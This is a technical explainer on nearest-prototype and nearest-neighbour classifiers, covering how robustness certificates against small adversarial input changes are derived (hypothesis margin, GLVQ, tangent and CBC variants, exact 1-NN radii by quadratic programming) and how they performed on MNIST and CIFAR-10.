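# Nearest-prototype and nearest-neighbour classifiers with exact robustness certificates

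## How distance-based classifiers decide, and what a robustness certificate states

A classifier is a rule that assigns an input, such as an image, to one of a fixed list of classes. A distance-based classifier stores labelled points, measures how far a new input is from each of them, and bases its answer on the closest. The method is among the oldest in machine learning. Its decisions are easy to inspect because anyone can look up the stored points that determined them.

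Interest in these classifiers comes partly from adversarial perturbations, which are small, deliberate changes to an input that alter the label a classifier gives it. For example, a classifier may label a handwritten 7 as a 1 after a change that a person wouldn't notice. Most of the research concerns neural networks, but Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, point out that nearest-neighbour methods, support vector machines and decision trees have the same weakness. Researchers have proposed many defences, but stronger attacks have broken a good share of them. A robustness certificate avoids this problem because it is a proof that no change up to a stated size can alter the label of a given input, whatever search method an attacker uses.

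### The nearest-prototype rule and its relatives

Let an input $x$ be a list of $d$ numbers, for an image usually one brightness value between 0 and 1 per pixel. A prototype is a point in the same space with a class label attached. A nearest-prototype classifier (NPC) computes the distance from the input to every prototype and returns the label of the closest one:

$$f(x) = c(w^*), \qquad w^* = \arg\min_{w} d(x, w),$$

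where $c(w)$ is the label of prototype $w$ and $d$ is the decision distance. A class may have several prototypes. The classifier gets an input right exactly when the closest prototype of the right class lies nearer than the closest prototype of any other class.

If every training example serves as a prototype, this rule is called one-nearest-neighbour (1-NN). The k-nearest-neighbour rule (k-NN) also keeps every training example but takes a majority vote among the k closest. Suppose the three closest examples, from nearest to farthest, are labelled 7, 1 and 1. 1-NN predicts 7, while k-NN with k = 3 predicts 1.

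*Prototype-based models in machine learning* (Biehl, Hammer and Villmann, 2016) describes two drawbacks of storing every training example. A naive program must compute the distance from each new input to every stored example. The class borders also follow every irregularity in the data, so a single mislabelled example creates a small region around itself where 1-NN returns the wrong label. A larger k can remove such regions, provided the training set is dense enough there.

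Learning vector quantization (LVQ) is the classical way to classify with fewer points. Teuvo Kohonen introduced it in the late 1980s, and the manual for his group's software, *LVQ_PAK* (Kohonen, Kangas and colleagues, 1992), gives the update rule for the first version, LVQ1. For a training example $x$ with closest prototype $m$, the rule replaces $m$ by $m + \alpha(x - m)$ if their labels agree and by $m - \alpha(x - m)$ if they differ. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the prototype moves a twentieth of the way towards the example or the same distance away from it. A later variant, LVQ2.1, adjusts two prototypes at once, one of the right class and one of a wrong class, and only when the example falls near the plane midway between them.

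These early rules were heuristics whose updates did not minimize any single objective. Nova and Estévez (2015), in *A Review of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers*, list sensitivity to the starting positions, slow convergence and instability among their faults. Newer versions train the prototypes' coordinates by gradient descent on an explicit loss. The best known is generalized learning vector quantization (GLVQ), whose loss compares a training example's distance to the nearest prototype of its own class with its distance to the nearest prototype of any other class.

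A learned prototype need not coincide with any training example, so a few prototypes can replace thousands of stored images. Voráček and Hein add that learned prototypes typically generalise better than 1-NN. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images, their 4,000 learned prototypes reached 97.3% accuracy, compared with 96.9% for 1-NN, but a GLVQ model, which also learns its prototypes, reached only 95.8%.

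### Measuring a change

A norm measures how small a change to an input is by turning the list of coordinate changes into a single number. If an attacker adds 0.3 to the first coordinate of a two-coordinate input and subtracts 0.4 from the second, the change is $\delta = (0.3, -0.4)$. Its ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, 0.7. Its ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length, $\sqrt{0.09 + 0.16} = 0.5$. Its ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change, 0.4. On an image, an ℓ∞ limit lets an attacker alter every pixel a little, whereas an ℓ1 limit caps the total change and so allows strong changes to only a few pixels. The norm ball of radius ε around $x$ is the set of all inputs within distance ε of $x$ in a given norm.

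The threat norm, which measures the size of the attacker's change, may differ from the decision distance. A classifier can pick the closest prototype by ℓ2 distance while its certificate covers ℓ∞ changes, because the decision distance is a design choice and the threat norm is an assumption about the attacker. Radii in different threat norms are not directly comparable. For example, changing each of the 28 × 28 = 784 pixels in an MNIST image by 0.3 gives a change of size 0.3 in ℓ∞ but √784 × 0.3 = 8.4 in ℓ2.

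One more tool is necessary, the dual norm. Many certificates come down to asking how far a weighted sum of the coordinates can rise if the attacker may spend a budget ε. Let the sum be $0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2$. Under an ℓ∞ budget the best move is to raise both coordinates by ε, and the sum rises by 1.4ε. Under an ℓ1 budget the attacker should put everything on the coordinate with the larger weight, for a rise of 0.8ε. Under an ℓ2 budget the best direction is that of the weights themselves, and the rise is ε, since $\sqrt{0.36 + 0.64} = 1$. The factors 1.4, 0.8 and 1 are the ℓ1, ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms of the weight vector $(0.6, 0.8)$. Hölder's inequality is the general statement:

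$$|\langle a, \delta \rangle| \le \|a\|_{q^*}\, \|\delta\|_q,$$

where $\langle a, \delta\rangle$ is the weighted sum of the changes, $q$ is the threat norm and $q^*$ its dual. The dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞, the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, and ℓ2 is its own dual. For every $a$ some $\delta$ reaches equality, which is why the inequality can give exact answers as well as bounds.

### Exact radius and certified radius

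Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann (2020), in *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms*, define an adversarial example as a valid input $x + \delta$ that lies on the decision boundary or in the region of another class. If pixels must stay between 0 and 1, for example, a change that takes a pixel outside that range does not count. Excluding invalid inputs can raise the classifier's measured robustness but never lower it.

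The minimal adversarial perturbation, or exact radius, is the size of the smallest such δ. If the classifier already gets an input wrong, the exact radius is zero by convention. A certified radius is a proven lower bound on the exact radius, and the certificate is exact when the two are equal. A successful attack gives an upper bound. If someone finds a change of size 0.8 that flips the label, the exact radius is at most 0.8. Saralajew and colleagues reserve "verification" for methods that compute the exact guarantee and "certification" for methods that compute fast bounds. They object to comparing the two only by the guarantees they return, since verification can take far longer.

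Papers usually report robustness as shares of a test set, measured at one chosen radius. Certified robust accuracy (CRA) is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly and for which there is a proof that no change within that radius alters the label. The upper bound on robust accuracy (URA) is the share that the classifier still labels correctly after an attack limited to the same radius. The example below uses an invented test set of ten inputs.

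| Input | Correct before any change? | Certified radius | Exact radius | Smallest label-changing perturbation found by an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 2 | yes | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 3 | yes | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | yes | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 5 | yes | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 6 | yes | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 7 | yes | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 8 | yes | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 9 | yes | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
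| 10 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary accuracy is 90%. Inputs 1 to 5 have a certified radius above 0.5, so CRA at that radius is 50%. The attack fails to flip inputs 1 to 7 within a budget of 0.5, so URA is 70%. True robust accuracy is 60%, but in practice nobody could tell this from CRA and URA alone. Input 6 is stable, but the bound is too weak to prove it. Input 7 is not stable, but the attack missed the change of size 0.4 that flips it.

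If an exact computation replaces the bound, the certified column matches the exact column and CRA rises to 60%. An exact method also finds the nearest point at which the label changes, which is the best possible attack, so URA falls to 60% and equals CRA. The classifier has not changed, so a low CRA can result from either a fragile classifier or a loose bound. The difference between the bound and the exact value can be large on real data. When Voráček and Hein recomputed the radii of a GLVQ model on MNIST exactly, its CRA at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58 was 67.1%, compared with 34.4% with the earlier bound.

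### Why the geometry helps

Take a right-class prototype $w_i$ and a wrong-class prototype $w_j$, with ℓ2 as the decision distance. The boundary between them consists of the points at equal distance from both. Squaring both distances and expanding gives

$$\|x\|^2 - 2\langle w_i, x\rangle + \|w_i\|^2 = \|x\|^2 - 2\langle w_j, x\rangle + \|w_j\|^2 .$$

The term $\|x\|^2$ cancels, and with it everything curved. What remains is

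$$\langle w_j - w_i,\, x\rangle = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|w_j\|^2 - \|w_i\|^2\right),$$

a linear equation, so the boundary is a hyperplane: a straight line in two dimensions, a flat plane in three. The distance from a point $z$ to a hyperplane $\langle a, x\rangle = b$, measured in threat norm $q$, is $|\langle a, z\rangle - b| / \|a\|_{q^*}$. This is Hölder's inequality again. The numerator is the amount by which the weighted sum has to change, and the dual norm is the most it can change per unit of budget.

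If $w_i$ is at $(0, 0)$ and $w_j$ is at $(0.6, 0.8)$, the boundary is the line $0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2 = 0.5$. For the input $z = (0.1, 0.2)$, the left side equals 0.22, so it has to rise by 0.28 to reach the boundary. The exact radius is 0.28/0.8 = 0.35 against ℓ1 changes, 0.28 against ℓ2 changes, and 0.28/1.4 = 0.2 against ℓ∞ changes. To check the ℓ∞ radius, adding 0.2 to both coordinates gives $(0.3, 0.4)$, the midpoint between the two prototypes.

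With many prototypes, each wrong-class prototype has a convex, flat-sided region of points that are at least as close to it as to every right-class prototype. The exact radius is the distance from the input to the nearest of these regions. Finding the closest point in a region is a convex optimisation problem that can be solved efficiently, and there is at most one such problem per wrong-class prototype.

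Exact robustness certificates are harder to compute for neural networks. In a ReLU network, each node computes a weighted sum of the values before it and replaces a negative result with zero. Each node therefore has two modes, and $n$ nodes have up to $2^n$ combinations of modes, each with its own linear formula. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. Their solver skipped many combinations and proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU nodes each, while earlier dedicated tools had handled 10 to 20 hidden nodes.

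The tools have improved considerably since then, but they still do not compute exact radii for large networks. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still call the field an open problem. The competition's benchmarks now include VGG16, a large image classifier, and vision transformers. But each task is a yes-or-no question about a fixed set of inputs, and a yes-or-no answer at one radius is easier to get than the exact radius. A tool that exceeds the time limit scores no points. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, uses mixed-integer programming, an exact method, only on smaller networks. On the rest, it computes bounds and tightens them by splitting the problem into cases.

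But the advantage of prototypes depends on the decision distance. Under ℓ1 or ℓ∞, the squared terms no longer cancel and the boundary between two prototypes is no longer flat. Voráček and Hein proved that the exact radius is then NP-hard to compute for most threat norms.

### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate applies to only one input, so each new input needs its own computation. A certified robust accuracy (CRA) of 60% on a test set estimates how often proofs will succeed on similar data.

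A stable label can still be wrong. For example, an input deep inside the region around a mislabelled training example will keep its wrong label under small changes. Tests account for such errors by counting a misclassified input as zero, but this requires the true label, which is not available in use. A certificate also applies only to the set of prototypes used to compute it. Someone who can add poisoned examples to the training data can change that set by shifting the prototypes or, with 1-NN, adding new ones.

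A smaller problem is that proofs usually assume exact real numbers, while computers round. Ladner and colleagues had to rewrite the competition's rules for counterexamples this year because results very near a boundary can change depending on how the arithmetic is done. Rounding could also change the decision of a prototype classifier whose two smallest distances agree to the last digit.

A certificate does not cover changes outside its norm ball, and for images this is the most serious omission. Sliding a handwritten digit two pixels to the left doesn't change how a person reads it, but it can turn black pixels white along the edge of every stroke. That is an ℓ∞ change of about 1, the largest possible, and no useful ℓ∞ certificate covers a change that large.

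## Learning vector quantization and the hypothesis margin

The cheapest certificate for a nearest-prototype classifier needs only two distances, and the classifier computes both of them anyway. Let $d^+$ be the distance from an input to the closest prototype of the right class and $d^-$ the distance to the closest prototype of any other class. Half the difference is the hypothesis margin:

$$m = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(d^- - d^+).$$

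If the classifier labels the input correctly, $m$ is a certified radius. For example, with ℓ2 as the decision distance, the input $z = (0,0)$ is at distance $d^+ = 1$ from the right-class prototype $a_1 = (0,1)$ and $d^- = 4$ from the wrong-class prototype $b = (4,0)$. This gives $m = 1.5$, so no change with an ℓ2 norm below 1.5 can alter the label of $z$.

### From generalization bounds to certificates

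Crammer, Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues brought the hypothesis margin into the study of LVQ in *Margin Analysis of the LVQ Algorithm* (2002). They wanted to bound the error of LVQ classifiers on new data, which nobody had done adequately in the method's first twenty years. They distinguished it from the sample margin, which is the distance from an input to the decision boundary and so equals the exact radius. The hypothesis margin is the largest $r$ such that every prototype may move by less than $r$, in any direction, without changing the input's label.

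In the example, the most damaging move shifts $a_1$ directly away from $z$ to $(0, 2.5)$ and $b$ directly towards $z$ to $(2.5, 0)$. Each prototype has then moved 1.5, and the two are tied at distance 2.5 from $z$. The formula includes the factor ½ because both prototypes move, each closing half the gap between their distances to $z$.

Crammer and colleagues preferred the hypothesis margin because the sample margin is hard to compute and can jump when a prototype moves slightly. They also stated that the hypothesis margin never exceeds the sample margin. For ℓ2 this inequality is already the robustness certificate, but they used it to argue about accuracy. Their theorem bounds the error rate on new data by the share of training examples with a margin below a threshold θ, plus a term that shrinks with more training examples and grows with more prototypes. This term contains the factor $\min(n+1,\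 64R^2/\theta^2)$, where $n$ is the number of coordinates and $R$ is the greatest length of an input. They call the bound dimension-free because $64R^2/\theta^2$ does not depend on $n$, but for 784-pixel images this value is the smaller of the two only if θ exceeds about $R/3.5$.

The same paper connects the margin to Kohonen's LVQ update rules. Gradient descent on a loss that decreases as the margin grows moves the closest right-class prototype towards the training example and the closest wrong-class prototype away from it. These updates match the LVQ rules apart from the step length, although LVQ1 moves only one prototype per example. *Dynamics and Generalization Ability of LVQ Algorithms* mentions similar generalization bounds for later variants that learn a weight for each coordinate.

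Saralajew and colleagues turned the margin into a robustness certificate in 2020 and extended it from ℓ2 to every seminorm. A seminorm assigns a size $\|x\|$ to each vector $x$ and satisfies three conditions:

- $\|x\| \ge 0$;
- $\|\alpha x\| = |\alpha|\,\|x\|$ for every number α (absolute homogeneity);
- $\|x + y\| \le \|x\| + \|y\|$ (the triangle inequality).

Unlike a norm, a seminorm can give nonzero vectors size zero. For instance, $\|(x_1, x_2)\| = |x_1|$ is a seminorm that ignores the second coordinate. A classifier that uses it as its decision distance gives the same label however much an attacker changes $x_2$, and the certificate counts such changes as having size zero. Seminorms are of practical interest because they include learned distances of the form $\|Qx\|_2$, where a matrix $Q$ weights the features by relevance. However, a good certificate in that seminorm does not guarantee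 robustness to small pixel changes, as the matrix variant GMLVQ illustrates.

The proof moves the prototypes instead of the input. Suppose adding δ to the input changes its assigned label. Moving every prototype by −δ instead gives the same distances, so it also changes the label, and each prototype moves by exactly $\|\delta\|$. By the definition of the hypothesis margin, $\|\delta\|$ must be at least $m$.

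### A proof from the triangle inequality alone

Moving a prototype by −δ makes sense only if points can be added and subtracted. Voráček and Hein found a proof that doesn't require these operations. Let $z$ be the original input, $x$ the changed input and $r = d(z, x)$ the size of the change.

1. Let $w^+$ be the right-class prototype closest to $z$. By the triangle inequality, $d(x, w^+) \le d(x, z) + d(z, w^+) = d^+ + r$. The change can carry the input away from $w^+$ by at most $r$.
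2. Let $w$ be any wrong-class prototype. The inequality also gives $d(z, w) \le d(z, x) + d(x, w)$, and therefore $d(x, w) \ge d(z, w) - r \ge d^- - r$. The change can bring the input closer to $w$ by at most $r$.
3. If $d^+ + r < d^- - r$, then $w^+$ is still closer to $x$ than every wrong-class prototype, and the label stands. Rearranging the condition gives $r < \tfrac12(d^- - d^+) = m$.

The lower bound on the radius does not require homogeneity, which Saralajew and colleagues needed only to show that the prototypes cannot safely move farther than $m$. The certificate thus holds for any semi-metric, meaning a non-negative, symmetric distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and the inputs need not be vectors. For example, let the distance between two words be the smallest number of letters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. If a word is 1 edit from the closest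 right-class prototype and 6 from the closest wrong-class one, then $m = 2.5$, and two or fewer edits cannot change its label.

A program that compares squared ℓ2 distances must take square roots before it computes $m$, because squared distance violates the triangle inequality. On a line, for example, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances of the two steps of length 1 add up to only 2. In the running example, half the difference of the squared distances would be 7.5, which is a false certificate. The proof also uses the decision distance to measure the attacker's change, so the threat must be measured in the same norm.

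### When the bound is tight

The bound is exact when a single change achieves the worst case in both steps 1 and 2, increasing the distance to $w^+$ and decreasing the distance to the wrong-class prototype, each by the full size of the change. Under ℓ2 this happens if the input lies on the line segment between the two prototypes. Saralajew and colleagues prove tightness with the simplest such case, an input that coincides with a prototype. The decision boundary is then at half the distance to the other prototype, which equals $m$.

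In the running example the best direction away from $a_1$ is at right angles to the best direction towards $b$, so any ℓ2 change has to compromise. The distance from $z$ to the boundary is $15/(2\sqrt{17}) \approx 1.82$, against a margin of 1.5. For one pair of prototypes under ℓ2, the general relation follows from the distance to a hyperplane once the difference of squares is factored:

$$\frac{(d^-)^2 - (d^+)^2}{2\,\|w^- - w^+\|_2} \;=\; m \cdot \frac{d^+ + d^-}{\|w^- - w^+\|_2}.$$

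The fraction on the right is at least 1, again by the triangle inequality. It is large when the input is far from both prototypes and the prototypes are close to each other. Put the input at 0 on a line, the right-class prototype at 1 and the wrong-class prototype at 2. The boundary is at 1.5, so the exact radius is 1.5, but $m = (2-1)/2 = 0.5$, a third of it. (The appendix of Voráček and Hein uses these distances and prints 1 for the margin, a slip.)

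Real images often resemble the second example more than the first. For one set of 4,000 ℓ2 prototypes trained on MNIST, Voráček and Hein report a mean hypothesis margin of 0.39 and a mean exact radius of 1.99. The difference is probably larger because they did not train those prototypes to enlarge the hypothesis margin.

The bound can be much tighter under other distances. With ℓ∞ as both decision distance and threat norm, the prototypes of the running example are still at distances 1 and 4. The attacker can now lower the second coordinate by 1.5 to move away from $a_1$ and raise the first by 1.5 to approach $b$, and the perturbation still has norm 1.5 because ℓ∞ counts only the largest coordinate change. At $(1.5, -1.5)$ both prototypes are at distance 2.5, so the margin of 1.5 is exact. On MNIST, the mean margin of Voráček and Hein's ℓ∞ prototypes was 0.3545, compared with 0.3616 for a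 stronger lower bound.

### Losses that enlarge the margin

GLVQ trains its prototypes by minimizing the average over the training set of

$$\mu = \frac{d^+ - d^-}{d^+ + d^-} = \frac{-2m}{d^+ + d^-}.$$

Here $m$ is negative for a misclassified example. The GLVQ loss lies between −1 and 1 and is negative exactly when the example is correctly classified. The input in the running example has a loss of −3/5 = −0.6. An input at distances 10 and 13 has the same margin, 1.5, but a loss of only −3/23 ≈ −0.13. GLVQ therefore enlarges margins relative to the distances, and a lower loss does not necessarily mean a larger certified radius.

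The triplet loss works on the margin itself. For a target radius ε it is

$$\max(0,\; d^+ - d^- + 2\varepsilon) = 2\max(0,\; \varepsilon - m),$$

which is zero once the margin reaches ε. With ε = 1.58, the running example still has a loss of 0.16. With ε = 1 it has none, and training makes no further effort on that input.

The division in the GLVQ loss is meant to prevent the unstable training that the triplet loss can cause. The triplet loss seems better suited to a certificate at a fixed radius, since the GLVQ loss has no target radius. Yet when Saralajew and colleagues compared the two on MNIST under ℓ∞, the GLVQ loss often gave higher certified accuracy at almost every radius. They also advise continuing to train after ordinary accuracy levels off, because certified accuracy keeps rising as long as the loss falls. Voráček and Hein object that the rescaled loss can no longer be interpreted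 directly in terms of robust accuracy, and they train on a certified radius instead.

### Tangent distances and probabilistic prototypes

A fixed point is a poor summary of a handwritten digit, because people write the same digit with different slants and stroke widths. Generalized tangent LVQ (GTLVQ) replaces each prototype by a flat subspace, the set of all points $t + B\theta$. The vector $t$ is an ordinary prototype, the columns of $B$ are learned directions of variation, and θ says how far to go along each. The tangent distance is the ℓ2 distance from the input to the closest point of the subspace:

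$$d(x) = \min_{\theta}\|x - t - B\theta\|_2 = \|(I - BB^{\mathsf T})(x - t)\|_2,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and the columns of $B$ are perpendicular and of length 1. If the subspace is the horizontal line through $(0,1)$, the input $(5,0)$ is at distance 1 from it, although it is more than 5 away from $(0,1)$. GTLVQ is in effect an ℓ2 classifier with infinitely many prototypes, so the hypothesis margin certifies it against ℓ2 changes without any modification.

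Robust soft LVQ (RSLVQ) lets all prototypes contribute to the decision. It gives class $l$ the probability

$$P(l \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{w:\,c(w)=l} e^{-\|x-w\|_2^2}}{\sum_{w} e^{-\|x-w\|_2^2}}$$

and trains the prototypes to give the right class a high probability, with the cross-entropy loss common in neural networks. The "robust" in its name does not refer to adversarial changes. Since the class with the highest sum need not own the closest prototype, the proof above does not apply, and Saralajew and colleagues included RSLVQ in their experiments to see what happens without the guarantee.

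### The 2020 experiments

They trained the three kinds of model on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes. Training took 1,000 passes through the data, with randomly shifted and rotated copies of the images. For GLVQ and RSLVQ they tried between 1 and 256 prototypes per class. They got upper bounds on robust accuracy from two standard gradient-based attacks, projected gradient descent for ℓ∞ and the Carlini–Wagner attack for ℓ2. The figures below are their reported error rates subtracted from 100%.

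| Data | Threat norm, radius | Model | Prototypes per class | Accuracy | URA | CRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.1 | GLVQ (ℓ∞) | 128 | 96.3% | 93.6% | 93.3% |
| MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.3 | GLVQ (ℓ∞) | 128 | 96.3% | 83.6% | 79.4% |
| MNIST | ℓ2, 1.58 | GLVQ (ℓ2) | 256 | 95.8% | 67.6% | 34.4% |
| MNIST | ℓ2, 1.58 | GTLVQ | 10 subspaces, 12 directions each | 97.1% | 74.1% | 44.7% |
| MNIST | ℓ2, 1.58 | RSLVQ | 128 | 98.3% | 15.7% | none |
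| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | GLVQ (ℓ∞) | 64 | 40.7% | 20.5% | 20.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | GLVQ (ℓ2) | 128 | 48.6% | 41.6% | 38.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | GTLVQ | 1 subspace, 100 directions | 59.5% | 51.0% | 44.0% |

Under ℓ∞ the certified and attacked accuracies are nearly equal, so the margin must be close to the exact radius for most inputs near the tested radii. For ℓ2 on MNIST they differ by 33 percentage points. This gap comes from the bound rather than the attack, because Voráček and Hein's exact recomputation put the true accuracy at 67.1%. GTLVQ certifies more images than GLVQ with fewer parameters (1.0 million against 2.0 million on MNIST, 3.1 million against 3.9 million on CIFAR-10), but on MNIST it also used a different loss (the triplet loss with ε = 1.58), which may account for some of the gain.

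RSLVQ is the most accurate of the three on MNIST but by far the least robust. Its accuracy falls to 6% under ℓ∞ changes of 0.1. This attack favours the GLVQ model trained with ℓ∞ distance, but a GLVQ model trained with ℓ2 distance still kept 81.6% accuracy under it. Storing prototypes is evidently not enough to make a classifier robust. RSLVQ differs from GLVQ in both its loss and its decision rule, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

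That ℓ2 model's certificate carries over poorly to ℓ∞ perturbations. On an MNIST image, an ℓ∞ change of size ε can have an ℓ2 norm of 28ε, so a certificate at ℓ∞ radius 0.1 requires an ℓ2 margin of 2.8. The model's certified accuracy at that radius was 2.9%.

Computing the certificate takes one extra arithmetic operation after classification. Saralajew and colleagues compare this with randomized smoothing, which certifies a neural network by classifying many noisy copies of each input, about 100,000 in the version they cite. That version takes 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, and GLVQ certifies the whole test set in the same time. They concede that smoothing certifies considerably more images.

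GLVQ did relatively well on three medical and biological datasets with only 8 to 10 features per example. On a breast-cancer dataset, GLVQ with 7 prototypes per class had a certified error of 7.3% at ℓ∞ radius 0.3, compared with 6.6% for the best boosted decision trees, a difference of one patient among the 137 test examples. Saralajew and colleagues picked the training run with the lowest certified error, so the figures are somewhat optimistic.

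### Rejecting inputs with a small margin

When a classifier is in use, an input's true label is unknown, and an attacker may already have changed the input. One can still compute a margin from the closest prototype and the closest prototype with a different label. If this margin is above ε, every point within ε of the input receives the same label. If an attacker changed the input by at most ε, the original image would have received that label too, so the attack did not change the classification. A classifier that rejects every input with a margin of ε or less therefore rejects every successful attack that changes the input by at most ε.

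The drawback is that the classifier also rejects unmodified inputs. On MNIST, the ℓ∞ GLVQ model rejected about 20% of the unmodified test images at a threshold of 0.3 and about 6% at 0.1. It had misclassified three of the first ten images rejected at 0.1, so rejection helped in those cases. Another three were correctly classified nines for which the closest competing prototype was a 4.

Detection is perfect only against attacks with a budget of at most ε. An attacker with a larger budget can move an image well into another class's region, where its margin is large again. Even a small budget may be enough to push a clean image's margin below the threshold, so that the classifier refuses to label it.

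### A certificate for combined evidence

Each certificate so far relies on a single closest prototype, but other classifiers add up evidence from many stored points. A radial-basis-function (RBF) network, for example, scores each class by a weighted sum of similarities that decrease with distance. Saralajew, Rana and colleagues (2024) prove a certificate for one such network, classification-by-components (CBC), in *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations*.

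The stored points of a CBC network, its components, carry no class label. The similarity of input $x$ to component $w_k$ is $s_k(x) = e^{-d(x, w_k)/\sigma_k}$, where $\sigma_k$ controls how fast it falls. Each class $c$ has weights $b_{c,k}$ that sum to 1 and numbers $r_{c,k}$ between 0 and 1, and its score is

$$p_c(x) = \sum_k b_{c,k}\left[\, r_{c,k}\, s_k(x) + (1 - r_{c,k})(1 - s_k(x)) \,\right].$$

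If $r_{c,k} = 1$, the presence of the component counts in favour of the class, and if $r_{c,k} = 0$, its absence does. For example, the presence of a closed loop at the bottom of a digit could count in favour of an 8, and its absence in favour of a 9.

The proof again starts from the triangle inequality. A change of size ε alters each distance by at most ε. If all components share the same σ, it multiplies each similarity by a factor between $e^{-\varepsilon/\sigma}$ and $e^{\varepsilon/\sigma}$. Now choose the worst factor for every term, so that the score of the right class $y$ comes out as low as possible and the score of a rival class $c'$ as high as possible. With $t = \varepsilon/\sigma$, the lead of $y$ over $c'$ is then at least $C e^{-t} + B + A e^{t}$, where

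$$\begin{aligned}
C &= \sum_k s_k(z)\left[b_{y,k}\, r_{y,k} + b_{c',k}(1 - r_{c',k})\right],\\
A &= -\sum_k s_k(z)\left[b_{y,k}(1 - r_{y,k}) + b_{c',k}\, r_{c',k}\right],\\
B &= \sum_k b_{y,k}(1 - r_{y,k}) - \sum_k b_{c',k}(1 - r_{c',k}).
\end{aligned}$$

This lower bound on the lead falls as $t$ grows. Setting it to zero gives a quadratic equation in $e^t$, and if $A$ is not zero, the solution is the certified radius

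$$\varepsilon = \sigma \ln \frac{B + \sqrt{B^2 - 4AC}}{2|A|}.$$

With several rival classes, the radius is the smallest such value, and if the $\sigma_k$ are unequal, the smallest $\sigma_k$ replaces σ. When only the presence of components counts, $B$ is zero and the radius becomes $\tfrac{\sigma}{2}\ln(p_y/p_{c'})$. If each class in the running example has a single component, $a_1$ and $b$ respectively, and σ = 1, the scores are $e^{-1}$ and $e^{-4}$. The radius is then 3/2, which again equals the hypothesis margin.

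The paper also proves theorems, with weaker constants, for squared distances, as in the usual Gaussian RBF network, and for the tangent distance. These guarantees cover changes to the input only for shallow networks, which compare the input directly with the components. If a neural network first transforms the input, the theorem certifies a radius in the transformed space, and the size of the corresponding pixel change is unknown.

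The experiments suggest that the bound is loose. On MNIST at ℓ2 radius 1, a CBC network with 20 components, trained to enlarge its certified radius, had an accuracy of 87.8% and a CRA of 15.2%. GLVQ with two prototypes per class had an accuracy of 80.5% and a CRA of 32.3%. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, the CBC network's accuracy was 62.8% and GLVQ's was 59.6%. A CBC network with tangent distances and ordinary training had an accuracy of 84.5% under attack but a CRA of zero. The paper attributes the low CRAs to repeated use of the triangle inequality, since each use assumes a worst case and the worst cases for different components may require the input to move in different directions. It does not explain why the networks without robust training withstand attacks so well.

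## One nearest neighbour: the exact radius by quadratic programming

Under ℓ2, the boundary between two prototypes is a hyperplane, so a certificate need not rely on the triangle inequality. Wang, Liu and colleagues used this to compute the exact radius of 1-NN in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (2019).

### From one pair to a quadratic program

Let $z$ be a correctly classified input, $w_i$ a right-class prototype and $w_j$ a wrong-class prototype. A change δ brings the input at least as close to $w_j$ as to $w_i$ if it reaches the hyperplane between them, that is, if

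$$\langle w_j - w_i,\ \delta\rangle \;\ge\; \tfrac12\left(\|z-w_j\|^2 - \|z-w_i\|^2\right).$$

The shortest such change runs at right angles to the hyperplane and has length

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\|z-w_j\|^2 - \|z-w_i\|^2}{2\,\|w_i - w_j\|}.$$

This is the pairwise bound. If the numerator is negative, $z$ is already closer to $w_j$ and the bound is zero.

In the running example, with $z = (0,0)$, $a_1 = (0,1)$ and $b = (4,0)$, the pairwise bound is $15/(2\sqrt{17}) \approx 1.819$, compared with a hypothesis margin of 1.5. The shortest change moves $z$ to $(1.765, -0.441)$, which is equally far from $a_1$ and $b$.

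If we add a second right-class prototype, $a_2 = (2,-2)$, the point $(1.765, -0.441)$ is at distance 2.28 from $b$ but only 1.58 from $a_2$, so it keeps the right label and isn't an adversarial example. The pair $a_2$ and $b$ doesn't give the exact radius either. Its bound is $8/(2\sqrt8) \approx 1.414$, but the corresponding change leads to $(1,1)$, which is much closer to $a_1$ than to $b$.

To change the label, the input has to get past both right-class prototypes at once:

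$$4\delta_1 - \delta_2 \ge 7.5, \qquad 2\delta_1 + 2\delta_2 \ge 4.$$

The shortest δ that satisfies both inequalities is $(1.9, 0.1)$, where both hold with equality. Its length, $\sqrt{3.62} \approx 1.903$, is the exact radius. The changed input is then at distance 2.10 from all three prototypes, and the slightest further step towards $b$ changes the label.

With more prototypes, there is one such problem for each wrong-class prototype $w_j$:

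$$\min_{\delta}\ \tfrac12\|\delta\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \langle w_j - w_i,\ \delta\rangle \ge \tfrac12\left(\|z-w_j\|^2 - \|z-w_i\|^2\right)\ \text{ for every right-class } w_i.$$

This is a convex quadratic program, so every local optimum is also a global one. Let $r_j$ be the length of the shortest δ for $w_j$. Any change that alters the label must bring the input at least as close to some wrong-class prototype as to every right-class one, so it satisfies the constraints of at least one program. The exact radius is therefore the smallest $r_j$.

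Simpler searches can miss the smallest change that alters the label. Wang and colleagues cite a claim by Sitawarin and Wagner that this change always points straight at a wrong-class training example. In the running example, moving the input straight towards $b$ changes its label only at $(2,0)$, after a distance of 2, but the smallest change has length 1.903. The error can be arbitrarily large, because the direction towards a wrong-class example can be almost parallel to the boundary.

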